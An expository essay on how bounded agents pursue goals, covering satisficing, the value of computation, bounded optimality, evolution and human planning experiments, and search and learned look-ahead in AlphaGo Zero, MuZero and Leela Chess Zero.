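A simple case is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Two sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 reach 0.6 and 0.6512 after nine steps, and 0.8 and 0.2096 after twelve. Someone who knows the starting number to ten decimal places can forecast about 33 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more.

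None of this stops an agent from maximising expected value. Suppose someone offers Ines a bet that costs £1 and pays £3 if the number is above one half after a thousand steps. Unless she knows the starting number to hundreds of decimal places, she can't predict the result, but the chance that it will be above one half is very nearly 50 per cent. The bet is worth about 50p on average, so if she wants money she should take it.

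Many of Ines's choices at the hospital are like this. She can't forecast which patients will arrive on a given day next winter, but she knows that flu will bring more of them, so she can support a vaccination campaign now. The details she can't foresee often make no difference to her choice. If two actions lead to the same probabilities for everything after next month, those later events add the same amount to the expected value of each, and she can leave them out of the comparison. Assuming that the probabilities are the same is a substantial assumption, since an action may change the distant future in ways she has some reason to think good or bad but can't estimate.

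She can also keep measuring. If she read the doubling number to within 0.0001 every ten steps, her error would never grow much beyond 0.1. Chaos can even help an agent that can act as well as observe. A push of 0.0001 moves the number by about 0.4 twelve steps later, so an agent that wanted the number above one half at step 100 could wait until step 88, measure it carefully and give it a very small push.

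## What pursuing a goal means when thinking has a cost

An agent that can't count on finding the best plan has to decide how hard to look for a good one, because looking takes time it could use for something else. If Ines sits up until two comparing ward rotas, she will be tired in the morning, and tired nurses make mistakes. Because her one goal is to save lives, she has a reason to stop thinking and go to bed. An agent that rarely searches may therefore still be pursuing a single fixed goal, as long as the goal influences what it does when it isn't searching.

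### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people set an *aspiration level*, a standard for what would be satisfactory, and take the first option they find that meets it. He called this *satisficing*. Economists had traditionally assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can work out which option is best, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated.

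Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. A seller who stops at $16,000 can still be pursuing money, even though $25,000 would be better, because offers may arrive one at a time and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. Simon shows that the seller should then hold out for the amount he can expect to get, on average, if he refuses the current offer and goes on choosing well. Suppose he will get one offer a day for three days, any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and he must sell by the end. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. If he follows that rule after refusing the first offer, he will get $16,250 on average, so on the first day he should hold out for more than $16,250.

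This seller satisfices and maximises at once, but he needs to know the chances of every later offer. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust until somebody meets it. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon explained that this cruder method avoids having to estimate the cost and benefit of further search in a situation that is already too complicated to optimise. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, and he thought the resulting choices might match the optimal ones in the long run.

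Looking for a good enough line of play instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10^24 ways. When Simon looked for a line that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

A seller who lowers his price hasn't changed his goal, since he would still rather have more money. So satisficing is compatible with a fixed goal, but it doesn't require one. Simon also describes people who compare jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common measure for these. They can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all four minimums.

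### What a thought is worth

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald tried to put a value on further thought, which Simon's seller avoids doing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that their *value of computation* is how much an agent can expect a computation to improve its final decision, if it goes on thinking as well as possible afterwards, minus the cost of all that thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best.

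Suppose Ines can keep the present ward rota, which is worth 10 by her reckoning, or adopt a new one, which is worth 12 or 6 with equal chance. She has the staffing figures in a drawer, and an evening's work on them would settle which. The new rota is worth 9 on average, so if she acts now she keeps the old one and gets 10. If she does the work first, half the time she adopts the new rota and gets 12, and half the time she keeps the old one and gets 10, which averages 11. Call the old rota *A*, the new one *B* and the cost of the evening *c*. The value of thinking is

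$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,B)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[A],\mathbb{E}[B])-c=11-10-c$$

so the evening is worthwhile only if it costs her less than 1.

Thinking is useful here only because it might change her choice. If the new rota were worth 9 or 5, she would keep the old one whatever she worked out, and she would have wasted the evening. Many of her daily choices are like that, and in many others the best option is hardly better than the worst. An agent that cares only about saving lives shouldn't search for the best way to butter toast. The search claim then fails because the goal itself is a reason not to search at every step.

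An agent can go wrong by valuing computations one at a time. Suppose the new rota's value is the sum of two parts, each worth 2 or 6 with equal chance, and each part takes an hour to work out. If the first part turns out to be 6, the new rota is worth 10 on average, which is no better than the old one. An agent that looks only one computation ahead therefore expects no gain from the first hour and never starts. But one time in four both parts are 6 and the new rota is worth 12, so working out both is worth half a point on average, before counting the time spent. To find this gain, the agent has to compare whole sequences of computations, just as a planner has to compare whole sequences of actions. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald themselves considered finding the best sequence intractable. It also reports that short-sighted versions still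 do better in approximate planning than methods that don't weigh their computations.

### Deciding whether to think

Ines also needs a few minutes to estimate whether an evening with the figures would be worthwhile. She could first consider whether the estimate is worth those minutes, but then she would have to decide whether to consider that. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes this regress formally. If an agent subtracts from each policy's value the cost of evaluating it, it has a new problem of perfect optimisation. Accounting for the cost of solving that problem creates a third, and so on. The higher problems needn't be easier than the original one. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved hardness results for three basic versions of the problem of choosing what to think about.

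The regress continues only if the agent insists on the best choice at every level. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) stops it by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level, and allows reasoning about reasoning without requiring it. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a practical version in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). People develop standing dispositions to spend more or less time on a decision, depending on how important and predictable it seems and how much they know. Ines might spend an evening on any decision that affects the ward for a month and no time on choosing a coffee. She applies this rule without first considering whether to apply it.

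If thinking counts as an action, the search claim can't hold in its strictest form, where an agent chooses every action by search. The agent would have to search before each search, so it could never begin, however fast its computer is. A global optimiser therefore has to start with a way of searching that it didn't choose at the time. It could still search before every action it takes in the outside world, which is all that DragonGod's definition seems to require.

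A rule about when to think may still be bad. If Ines habitually thought for a week about each cup of coffee, the regress would stop, but few patients would benefit. Judging this habit by its effect on one cup isn't enough, because she will apply it to thousands.

### The best program instead of the best action

Russell later suggested judging the whole program that produces an agent's thoughts and actions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start from perfect rationality, which they define as

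$$f_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

Here *f* is any policy, **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with their probabilities, and *V* is the expected value of what happens. The maximum covers every policy, including those no machine could compute in time. For example, a chess program that always finds the perfect move might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

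They replace this with *bounded optimality*:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

*M* is the agent's machine, and *L_M* is the set of programs that the machine can run. A program's value depends on what the machine does and when it does it, so a program that thinks too long gets worse results. A bounded-optimal agent's program does at least as well overall as any other program in *L_M*, even if more thought could have improved some of the agent's choices.

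Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a mail-sorting machine that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has a quick procedure that takes one second and earns 0.6 points a letter on average, and a careful one that takes five seconds and earns 0.9. The best program uses only the quick procedure if a letter arrives every four seconds, and only the careful one if a letter arrives every eight. Russell and Subramanian prove more generally that, with a known deadline, the best program of this kind is the single procedure with the highest quality that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after that deduction.

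The answer changes if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quick procedure alone then averages 0.54, because a tenth of the time the letter arrives before the procedure finishes. The careful procedure alone averages 0.45. Running the quick procedure first, then the careful one, and using the better result available when the letter arrives averages 0.66.

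If the quick procedure is a learned network and the careful one is a search, the best program contains only the network when letters arrive every four seconds, only the search when they arrive every eight, and both when the timing is uncertain. Search is one way a program can use its time, and it has to be worth the time it takes. The best program doesn't have to contain a statement of the goal either. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's way of specifying the problem, and say an agent may represent it but doesn't have to.

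Finding the best program is usually infeasible. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, or roughly 10 to the power of 20 million. At least one of these has the best expected score, so this ideal, unlike perfect rationality, is achievable in principle. But there are far too many programs to try them all, and the results on storing and finding good policies suggest that no general shortcut exists. Russell and Subramanian constructed optimal programs only for simple cases such as the mail sorter, whose program is a sequence of ready-made procedures.

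An outer selection process can make progress without solving this problem, because it only has to keep the programs that do better than others. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) relates bounded optimality to one such process, automated machine learning, in which software searches for good learning software. Selection can also penalise an agent for thinking without anyone estimating how large the penalty should be. An animal that stands still to calculate while a lion approaches leaves fewer descendants than one that runs, and a mail sorter that decides too slowly causes jams that count against it.

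If we accept this reply, though, we can no longer claim that the program is optimal. Selection may stop at a program that no small change improves, and a better program may need a completely different design. Bounded optimality is most useful as a standard that real agents can approach, and by that standard an agent that rarely searches can be doing very well. A mail sorter could meet the standard without caring about letters, so meeting it does not show that the goal in the formula is the agent's own.

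### A standard and a way of deciding

Moral philosophers have long distinguished what makes an act right from how a person should choose what to do. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. An old objection is that someone who believed this would treat even close relationships as a means to an end. Railton imagines John, who explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that he knows her needs better than anyone else, so he is well placed to help her. Anne could reasonably feel hurt by this, although John is kind to her and means what he says.

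Railton answers that consequentialism can be a standard for judging acts without being a method for choosing them. *Subjective* consequentialism requires people to try to work out, at each choice, which act would do the most good. *Objective* consequentialism requires only that they do that act, however they chose it. Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to meeting the objective standard by whatever ways of thinking work best. His example is another husband, Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. But Juan has thought about whether a life built around close relationships is defensible when other people are needier, and he would try to live differently if he concluded that it wasn't.

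The calculating Ines is a subjective consequentialist, and the Ines who reviews her habits once a month is a sophisticated one. Railton accepts that such habits sometimes lead to the wrong act. A nurse who has trained herself to act at once in an emergency will occasionally do harm that a minute's thought would have prevented. She should still train herself this way if hesitating would do more harm overall, because nobody can develop a habit that operates only when it helps. Railton still counts those harmful acts as wrong, even though they came from a good habit, because the habit is a fallible way of meeting a fixed standard.

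In some of his examples, deliberation itself harms performance, so a faster brain wouldn't help. A tightrope walker mustn't reflect on the value of concentration while crossing. A tennis player who is obsessed with winning plays better once he learns to enjoy the game for its own sake, though he would have given up this approach if his results had got worse. People who want something badly may therefore have reason not to think about it, even if thinking took no time or effort.

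### Settled plans

Carrying out a plan one has already made falls between following a standing habit and calculating afresh. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people form plans partly to limit how much they have to think later. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) use this idea to design an artificial agent. Once the agent has decided to read a certain book today, it can focus on whether to borrow or buy it and ignore most of the other things it might do with the day. It can also leave details open, such as how to pay, until it needs them.

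The agent checks each new option with a *compatibility filter*, which passes only options that fit its existing plans. The check has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the filter would save nothing. Because plans rest on incomplete knowledge, the design also includes a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan anyway. For example, Ines should stop on her way to the bookshop if someone collapses in front of her.

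How sensitive the override should be depends on the value of computation. Suppose that in a month Ines meets 100 options that clash with her plans, and that considering each one reduces her total value by 0.1. Five of them would lead her to change her plan and gain 1 each time. Considering all 100 would gain her 5 and lose her 10, while ignoring them all would leave her total unchanged. If an easily noticed signal, such as a raised voice or a worried colleague, made her consider only ten, including four of the good ones, she would gain 4 and lose 1. This net gain of 3 is better than the result of considering all the options or none, even though she would miss one good option and consider six others without benefit.

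Bratman and colleagues point out that an observer might see that the agent would have changed its plan if it had deliberated. This doesn't prove that the agent is badly designed or that it doesn't want what it failed to get, because an override sensitive enough to catch every such case might do the agent more harm than good. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* makes the stronger claim that a realistic agent should choose its actions by choosing plans, and can't aim to find the optimal plan.

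### What makes the goal the agent's own

Juan doesn't think about the general good while he makes Linda's dinner, and the monthly Ines doesn't think about lives saved while she plays chess. Railton uses a counterfactual condition to explain how a goal can still direct someone in this position. Juan needn't act for the sake of the good, but he wouldn't go on acting as he does if he thought that doing so was incompatible with a morally defensible life. In the same way, chess serves Ines's goal if she would give it up on finding that it made her careless at work. If she kept playing anyway, she would want chess for its own sake, and the reach claim would be false of her.

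Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton has not solved the problem about friendship. What kind of relationship two people have depends on the conditions that govern it as well as on their motives, and a consequentialist's relationships remain subject to the wrong sort of condition. Linda might be dismayed to learn that Juan would leave her if doing so had better consequences overall. Cocking and Oakley may be right about consequentialism, but they assume that a goal can govern a relationship while playing no part in a person's everyday motives. That assumption supports the idea that a goal can direct an agent that seldom consults it.

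The agent itself has to be ready to change behaviour that no longer serves its goal. Ines notices for herself when a habit has gone wrong and replaces it. By contrast, if the post office introduces new postcodes, a mail sorter will keep sending letters to the old bins until engineers notice the problem and reprogram it.

Readiness to change a habit is also of little use if the agent can't tell when the habit has gone wrong. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which two departments managed together. Their heads seemed to agree about what the playgrounds were for, but they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and staff to supervise the children. Neither could measure how much another dollar spent on either would contribute to the shared goal. One judged the playgrounds as green spaces in a crowded city and the other as places for children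 to play with adult help. Simon found throughout organisations that when people can't connect a goal to their actions, they judge their decisions by a more tangible subgoal. Each man might sincerely have promised to change his mind if his subgoal stopped serving the larger goal, but he couldn't tell whether it had.

So an agent can meet the counterfactual test to different degrees. Ines can learn fairly easily whether the tram makes her late, but she may never learn whether chess costs lives. Her goal therefore affects her travel much more than how she spends her Tuesday evenings. Any bounded agent with one fixed goal would be similarly uneven, and an observer would struggle to distinguish it from an agent with one main goal and a few independent ones.

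A goal can even give an agent reason to abandon it. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people follow the ethics of Immanuel Kant, which forbids certain acts whatever their consequences. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton says this wouldn't refute consequentialism as a standard, since converting would be right by that standard. But someone who converted would no longer have the old goal or be ready to return to it. If the demon demanded that Ines stop caring about saving lives, and agreeing would save the most lives, she could serve her fixed goal best by giving it up.

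## Evidence from evolution and human planning

Both sides in this dispute cite evolution and humans as examples. DragonGod says that evolution optimises totally for inclusive genetic fitness, but that humans do not optimise totally for anything. nostalgebraist cites humans as very capable agents whose goals change.

### Is evolution a global optimiser?

Evolution does not plan, so it fits DragonGod's definition only loosely. But its standard of success, leaving more copies of one's genes, stays the same even though the traits that achieve it change with the climate and the competition.

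But not every trait of an organism exists because it helped reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that a useless mutation can spread through a whole species by luck, and that selection can't act on differences too small to affect reproduction.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster seems to contradict DragonGod outright. He calls natural selection a "locally maximizing machine" and man a globally maximising one. He uses "global maximisation" to mean the ability to accept a loss, or pass up a small gain, now for a larger gain later.

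Suppose a protein can take three forms, and animals with form A leave 2 surviving offspring on average, those with B leave 2.1 and those with C leave 2.5. Single mutations can turn A into B or A into C, but not B into C. If B arises first, it spreads through the population, because selection favours B over A regardless of what could evolve later, and C is then out of reach. Now suppose instead that animals with B leave only 1.9 offspring, and that the only route from A to C runs through B. Selection then keeps the population at A, because animals with B leave fewer offspring than those with A.

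People can accept a loss for the sake of a later gain. An investor gives up spending today to have more to spend later. A patent slows the spread of an invention, but the prospect of patents encourages people to invent more. People can also make large jumps in design, such as the one from the horse-drawn carriage to the motor car. Elster doubts that any ordinary mutation could make a jump that large.

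His model of evolution is deliberately simple, with no sex, no luck and only small mutations. He accepts that evolution sometimes reaches the highest peak anyway, for example when the environment changes and a structure that evolved for one purpose turns out to suit another. But that happens by chance, whereas people have a general ability to look past a temporary loss.

Elster and DragonGod can both be right, because Elster asks how well a process searches and DragonGod asks how much of an agent's activity one goal governs. A couple saving for a house maximise globally in Elster's sense, but they optimise locally in DragonGod's sense if the house is one of many things they want. Evolution is the reverse case, since it applies one standard to almost everything it affects but searches rather badly.

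Elster also thinks we may presume that people reach global maxima, so that only their failures need explaining. This is harder to accept, because planning takes so much computation that we should expect a bounded agent to miss the best plan often.

Evolution is also slow. The estimate of 75 bits of selection per generation, in the comments on *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, was generous. One commenter thought that people who call evolution slow assume only 1 to 5 bits. At 5 bits, evolution would need 15,000 generations to match the 75,000 bits in a programmer's thousand lines of code. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is 375,000 years.

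The commenter who had made the comparison with programming accepted the reply that evolution selects for something far harder to evaluate. That reply doesn't depend on the count.

### Executing adaptations

Although natural selection has a single standard, reproductive success, Tooby and Cosmides argue that the organisms it produces are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. Natural selection shaped Ines's mechanisms long ago and can't adjust what she does in her kitchen now. Her behaviour there results from those mechanisms and whatever she finds in the kitchen. Some of the mechanisms probably do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby, rather than fitness itself.

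Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, conclude that an organism behaves adaptively today only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to its adaptations. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when they were often close to starving and the best food available was apples and roast rabbit, but it now leads them to eat chocolate.

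"Adaptation-executer" and "fitness-maximiser" imply different behaviour when circumstances change, so they are more than two compatible descriptions of how an organism works and why. A chess computer does maximise by executing instructions, but it switches to a different move as soon as that move scores better. Ines's sweet tooth doesn't fade when she reads that sugar is bad for her. She may eat less of it, but she does so to stay healthy, not to have more descendants. By Railton's counterfactual test, fitness is not her goal, because learning that a habit lowered her fitness would not by itself lead her to drop it.

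Tooby and Cosmides also make a much stronger claim, that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. No agent could calculate how every mouthful would affect its descendants, but the Ines who reviews her habits monthly has a fixed goal without making such calculations, and fitness could be a goal of the same kind. For example, a man could decide that he wanted as many descendants as possible, offer his sperm to every clinic that would take it, and otherwise live by habit.

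Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a creature which reasoned purely about reproduction is possible in principle. Instead of instincts shaped by its ancestors' history, it could have the same information as knowledge to reason from. But evolution couldn't build such a creature, because it can't redesign a whole brain at once the way a programmer can restructure a program. Brains had also been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that can't foresee what fatty food will do for its young has to like fat for its own sake. Elster's protein is under the same constraint, since each step towards a design has to bring an immediate benefit, however good the final design might be.

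### Planning and habit in a two-step game

Experiments on human planning bear more directly on the search claim. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a game in which habit and planning lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, the player chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen the rest of the time. Each second screen offered two more symbols, each with some chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

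Suppose Ines picks the left symbol, which usually leads to the red screen. This time it leads to the blue one, and she wins. Habit would make her pick left again, since she picked left and won. But if the win has raised her estimate of the blue screen to 60p, while red is still worth 50p, then

$$\text{left}=0.7\times 50+0.3\times 60=53\text{p},\qquad \text{right}=0.3\times 50+0.7\times 60=57\text{p}$$

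A planner would therefore switch to the right symbol, even though she has just won with the left.

The players used both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two ways of valuing the symbols, and the median player's mixture was 61 per cent habit and 39 per cent planning. Of the seventeen players, fourteen showed a clear effect of habit, ten showed a clear effect of planning, and seven showed both.

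Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, reflected planning as well as habit, contrary to the standard view that they reflect habit alone. The planning signal was stronger in players whose choices showed more planning. So although search and habit are easy to distinguish in theory, they may not belong to separate systems in the brain.

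The 39 per cent is not an estimate of how much people plan in everyday life. Players had two seconds for each choice, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that planning brought little extra reward in this version of the game. A player might reasonably have decided that planning was not worth the effort. The game also has so few branches that a player could consider them all, as *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out, which is rarely possible with real plans.

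### How far ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a harder game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, and there are 45 million ways to play the first five moves.

No player examines 45 million lines, so van Opheusden and colleagues modelled players as searching selectively. Their model scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, explores the most promising line first and drops lines that score poorly. It also occasionally leaves a pattern out of the count, just as people overlook patterns. It predicted 41 per cent of the moves made by 40 people playing each other, far more than chance.

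Thirty other people then practised over five sessions, planning about a quarter of a move further ahead with each session. By the end they had gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to win about 63 per cent of the points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning also deepened with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version.

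*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates this result to an old argument about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly look ahead. In the model, players do both, using learned patterns to choose which lines to search.

Van Opheusden and colleagues' model fit best with a planning depth of four to six moves, more than players report and more than earlier studies found. They caution that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled.

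When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit.

People look far fewer moves ahead in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 board games, most of them variations on noughts and crosses, and studied over 1,000 people. In one experiment, 302 people played 1,808 matches, never playing the same game twice. A model that looked only one step ahead, and evaluated whether a move helped the player or blocked the opponent, predicted their moves better than one that looked about five steps ahead. It predicted better in 37 of 41 games. Towards the end of a match, when fewer moves were left, models that looked further ahead predicted moves about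 as well. The games all resembled ones that people already knew, so people might think differently about a wholly unfamiliar problem.

People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning. The researchers compared each person's first attempt with the choices of eight artificial planners, each of which looked a different number of steps ahead, from one to eight. At each level of difficulty, the planner that matched people most often looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle.

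These results fit local optimisation well. People search when a task calls for it, and how far they search depends on practice, time and the difficulty of the problem. But none of these experiments could have identified a global optimiser, because the experimenters supplied the goal. If the calculating Ines had signed up to earn money for malaria nets, she might have played like everybody else. The experiments provide evidence about the search claim, but almost none about whether a person's choices outside the laboratory serve one fixed goal.

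Collins and colleagues found one small sign of mixed goals. Players could offer a draw, and their opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. In an exploratory analysis, the decision whether to accept depended mainly on what a player could expect to win by playing on. But people were willing to play on for slightly lower expected winnings if the game was fun.

### Fixed goals for a while

Ruthenis agrees with DragonGod that human beings are not wrapper-minds. Replying to a commenter on his essay who said that people don't have an objective function, even approximately, he agreed but added that people have the machinery to be wrapper-minds. In his view, someone working through a problem reasons essentially as a wrapper-mind would, keeping the goal fixed until they solve the problem or abandon it. People can also keep this up for much longer, within the limits of their willpower, if they care enough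 about something, such as earning a first million dollars or preventing human extinction. Most seldom do, and they switch targets all the time as their values drift.

He thinks people face a trade-off. Someone who steadily accumulates money and influence will have more to spend on whatever they turn out to value. But people also value changing their minds and being a little inconsistent as part of being human, and they would lose that if they committed permanently to one goal.

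This is a plausible description of people, though Ruthenis offers no data for it. It also implies that a person can behave like a fixed-goal agent for years without being one. Suppose Ines spends three years doing nothing but studying to become a doctor. She took up that goal because of other things she cares about, and she could drop it immediately if her mother fell ill, whereas a wrapper-mind could not drop its goal.

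### Other agents

Some of what limits people may not limit other agents. Evolution had to build the human mind in small steps that were each immediately useful, starting from brains that were already driven by rewards. A designer can accept a worse version this year to get a better one next year, which Elster says people can do and natural selection can't. An agent with a larger memory than ours could also hold more of a plan in mind. The argument from computation would still apply to it, because that argument doesn't depend on human habits.

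The human case shows that an agent can be very capable without one fixed goal, and that a process that selects by a single standard can produce agents that don't care about that standard. But we can't tell from this one case how often either happens. Ruthenis can reply that evolution was pushing our ancestors towards a single goal and stopped halfway, while DragonGod can reply that it was never heading there. To choose between them, we would want to count how many intelligent species, out of many with different histories of selection, ended up with one goal, but humans are the only species we have that can tell us what they want.

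## How much search AI systems do, and where it happens

Researchers can look for planning inside an AI system. They can also switch the planning off to see how well the system does without it, which nobody can do with a person. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

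### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates how likely the player is to win. The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead it runs a series of simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of play. At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

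$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad\text{where}\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the average for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

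Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, let *U* equal P/(1+N) and let every *Q* start at 0, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program tries A first. If that leads to a position worth 0.1, A's total (*Q* + *U*) is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which still beats B's 0.3. The next simulation goes further down the same branch and finds a position worth −0.1. A's average falls to 0 and its total to 0.2, so the program tries B next. If B leads to a position worth 0.5, its total rises to 0.65 and the program keeps exploring it. The program has not yet tried C, but it may do so later, because in the full formula the bonus for neglected moves grows as the search goes on.

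Earlier versions of AlphaGo judged positions partly by playing quick games from them to the end. AlphaGo Zero relies on the learned value alone.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves, and 1,600 simulations could cover only about 1 per cent of them. The program has one fixed goal and is given the rules and the full board position. Within a game it satisfies fixity, reach and search, but it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play, because these multiply in the same way as Ines's plans for her day.

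Silver and colleagues measured how much search improved AlphaGo Zero's play. With five seconds a move, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, playing its most probable move each time. If the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

But the network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The network learned much of its skill from search. After each round of games, training moved the network's move probabilities closer to the search results, which gave the next searches better starting guesses. Over 40 days and 29 million games, this process built the results of a great deal of search into a network that can choose moves without searching.

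### When planning helps

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of search in MuZero, a later program that learns how its environment works instead of starting with the rules. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

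| Where the program searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| In working out what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| In choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| In both | 90.3 |
| In both, and in choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. In a separate comparison that left out Go, searching after training was worth only 7.4 points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search after training. The search during training didn't need to be deep. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

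More search sometimes made the program worse. When Hamrick and colleagues allowed 625 simulations a move, many more than usual, the median score was 4.7 points lower than normal, possibly because small errors in the learned model accumulated. They also replaced the selective search with one that examined every move in turn, and performance collapsed even when they supplied a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, this search did much worse than the network without search. The learned values seem to have been unreliable for moves that the network would rarely make, and an exhaustive search uses them without discounting them.

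This supports Millidge's prediction that advanced systems will be mostly amortised. It also adds a reason besides speed for agents to rely on habit, since an agent with poor estimates can make worse choices by considering more options. Hamrick and colleagues caution that their tasks may not demand much reasoning. They also mostly tested each agent on the task it had practised. On unfamiliar mazes, search with an accurate simulator helped somewhat, though less than practice on those mazes would have.

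### Looking for search inside a network

A program may still search after its tree search is switched off, if its network has learned to search internally. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge thought this possible but difficult for the networks of the time. A typical network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and can't repeat steps or explore branches as a tree search does.

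Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict something from them, such as a chess program's move after next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's outputs far in advance, although the task requires no planning.

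*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, those activations affected the result.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used both methods on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They studied its network without the tree search, so each move came from a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could look for signs of future moves in the activations for the squares where those moves would end.

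In one of the researchers' chess puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers made a second version of each puzzle with a small change that altered the best move but that a weaker network tended to miss. They then copied the network's activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where White's second move would end, here h4, could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent, whereas copying those for the most influential unrelated square would reduce it to about 37 per cent. A probe also predicted White's second move correctly 92 per cent of the time.

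Jenner and colleagues found one component that often carried information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection could cut the probability of the right move from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

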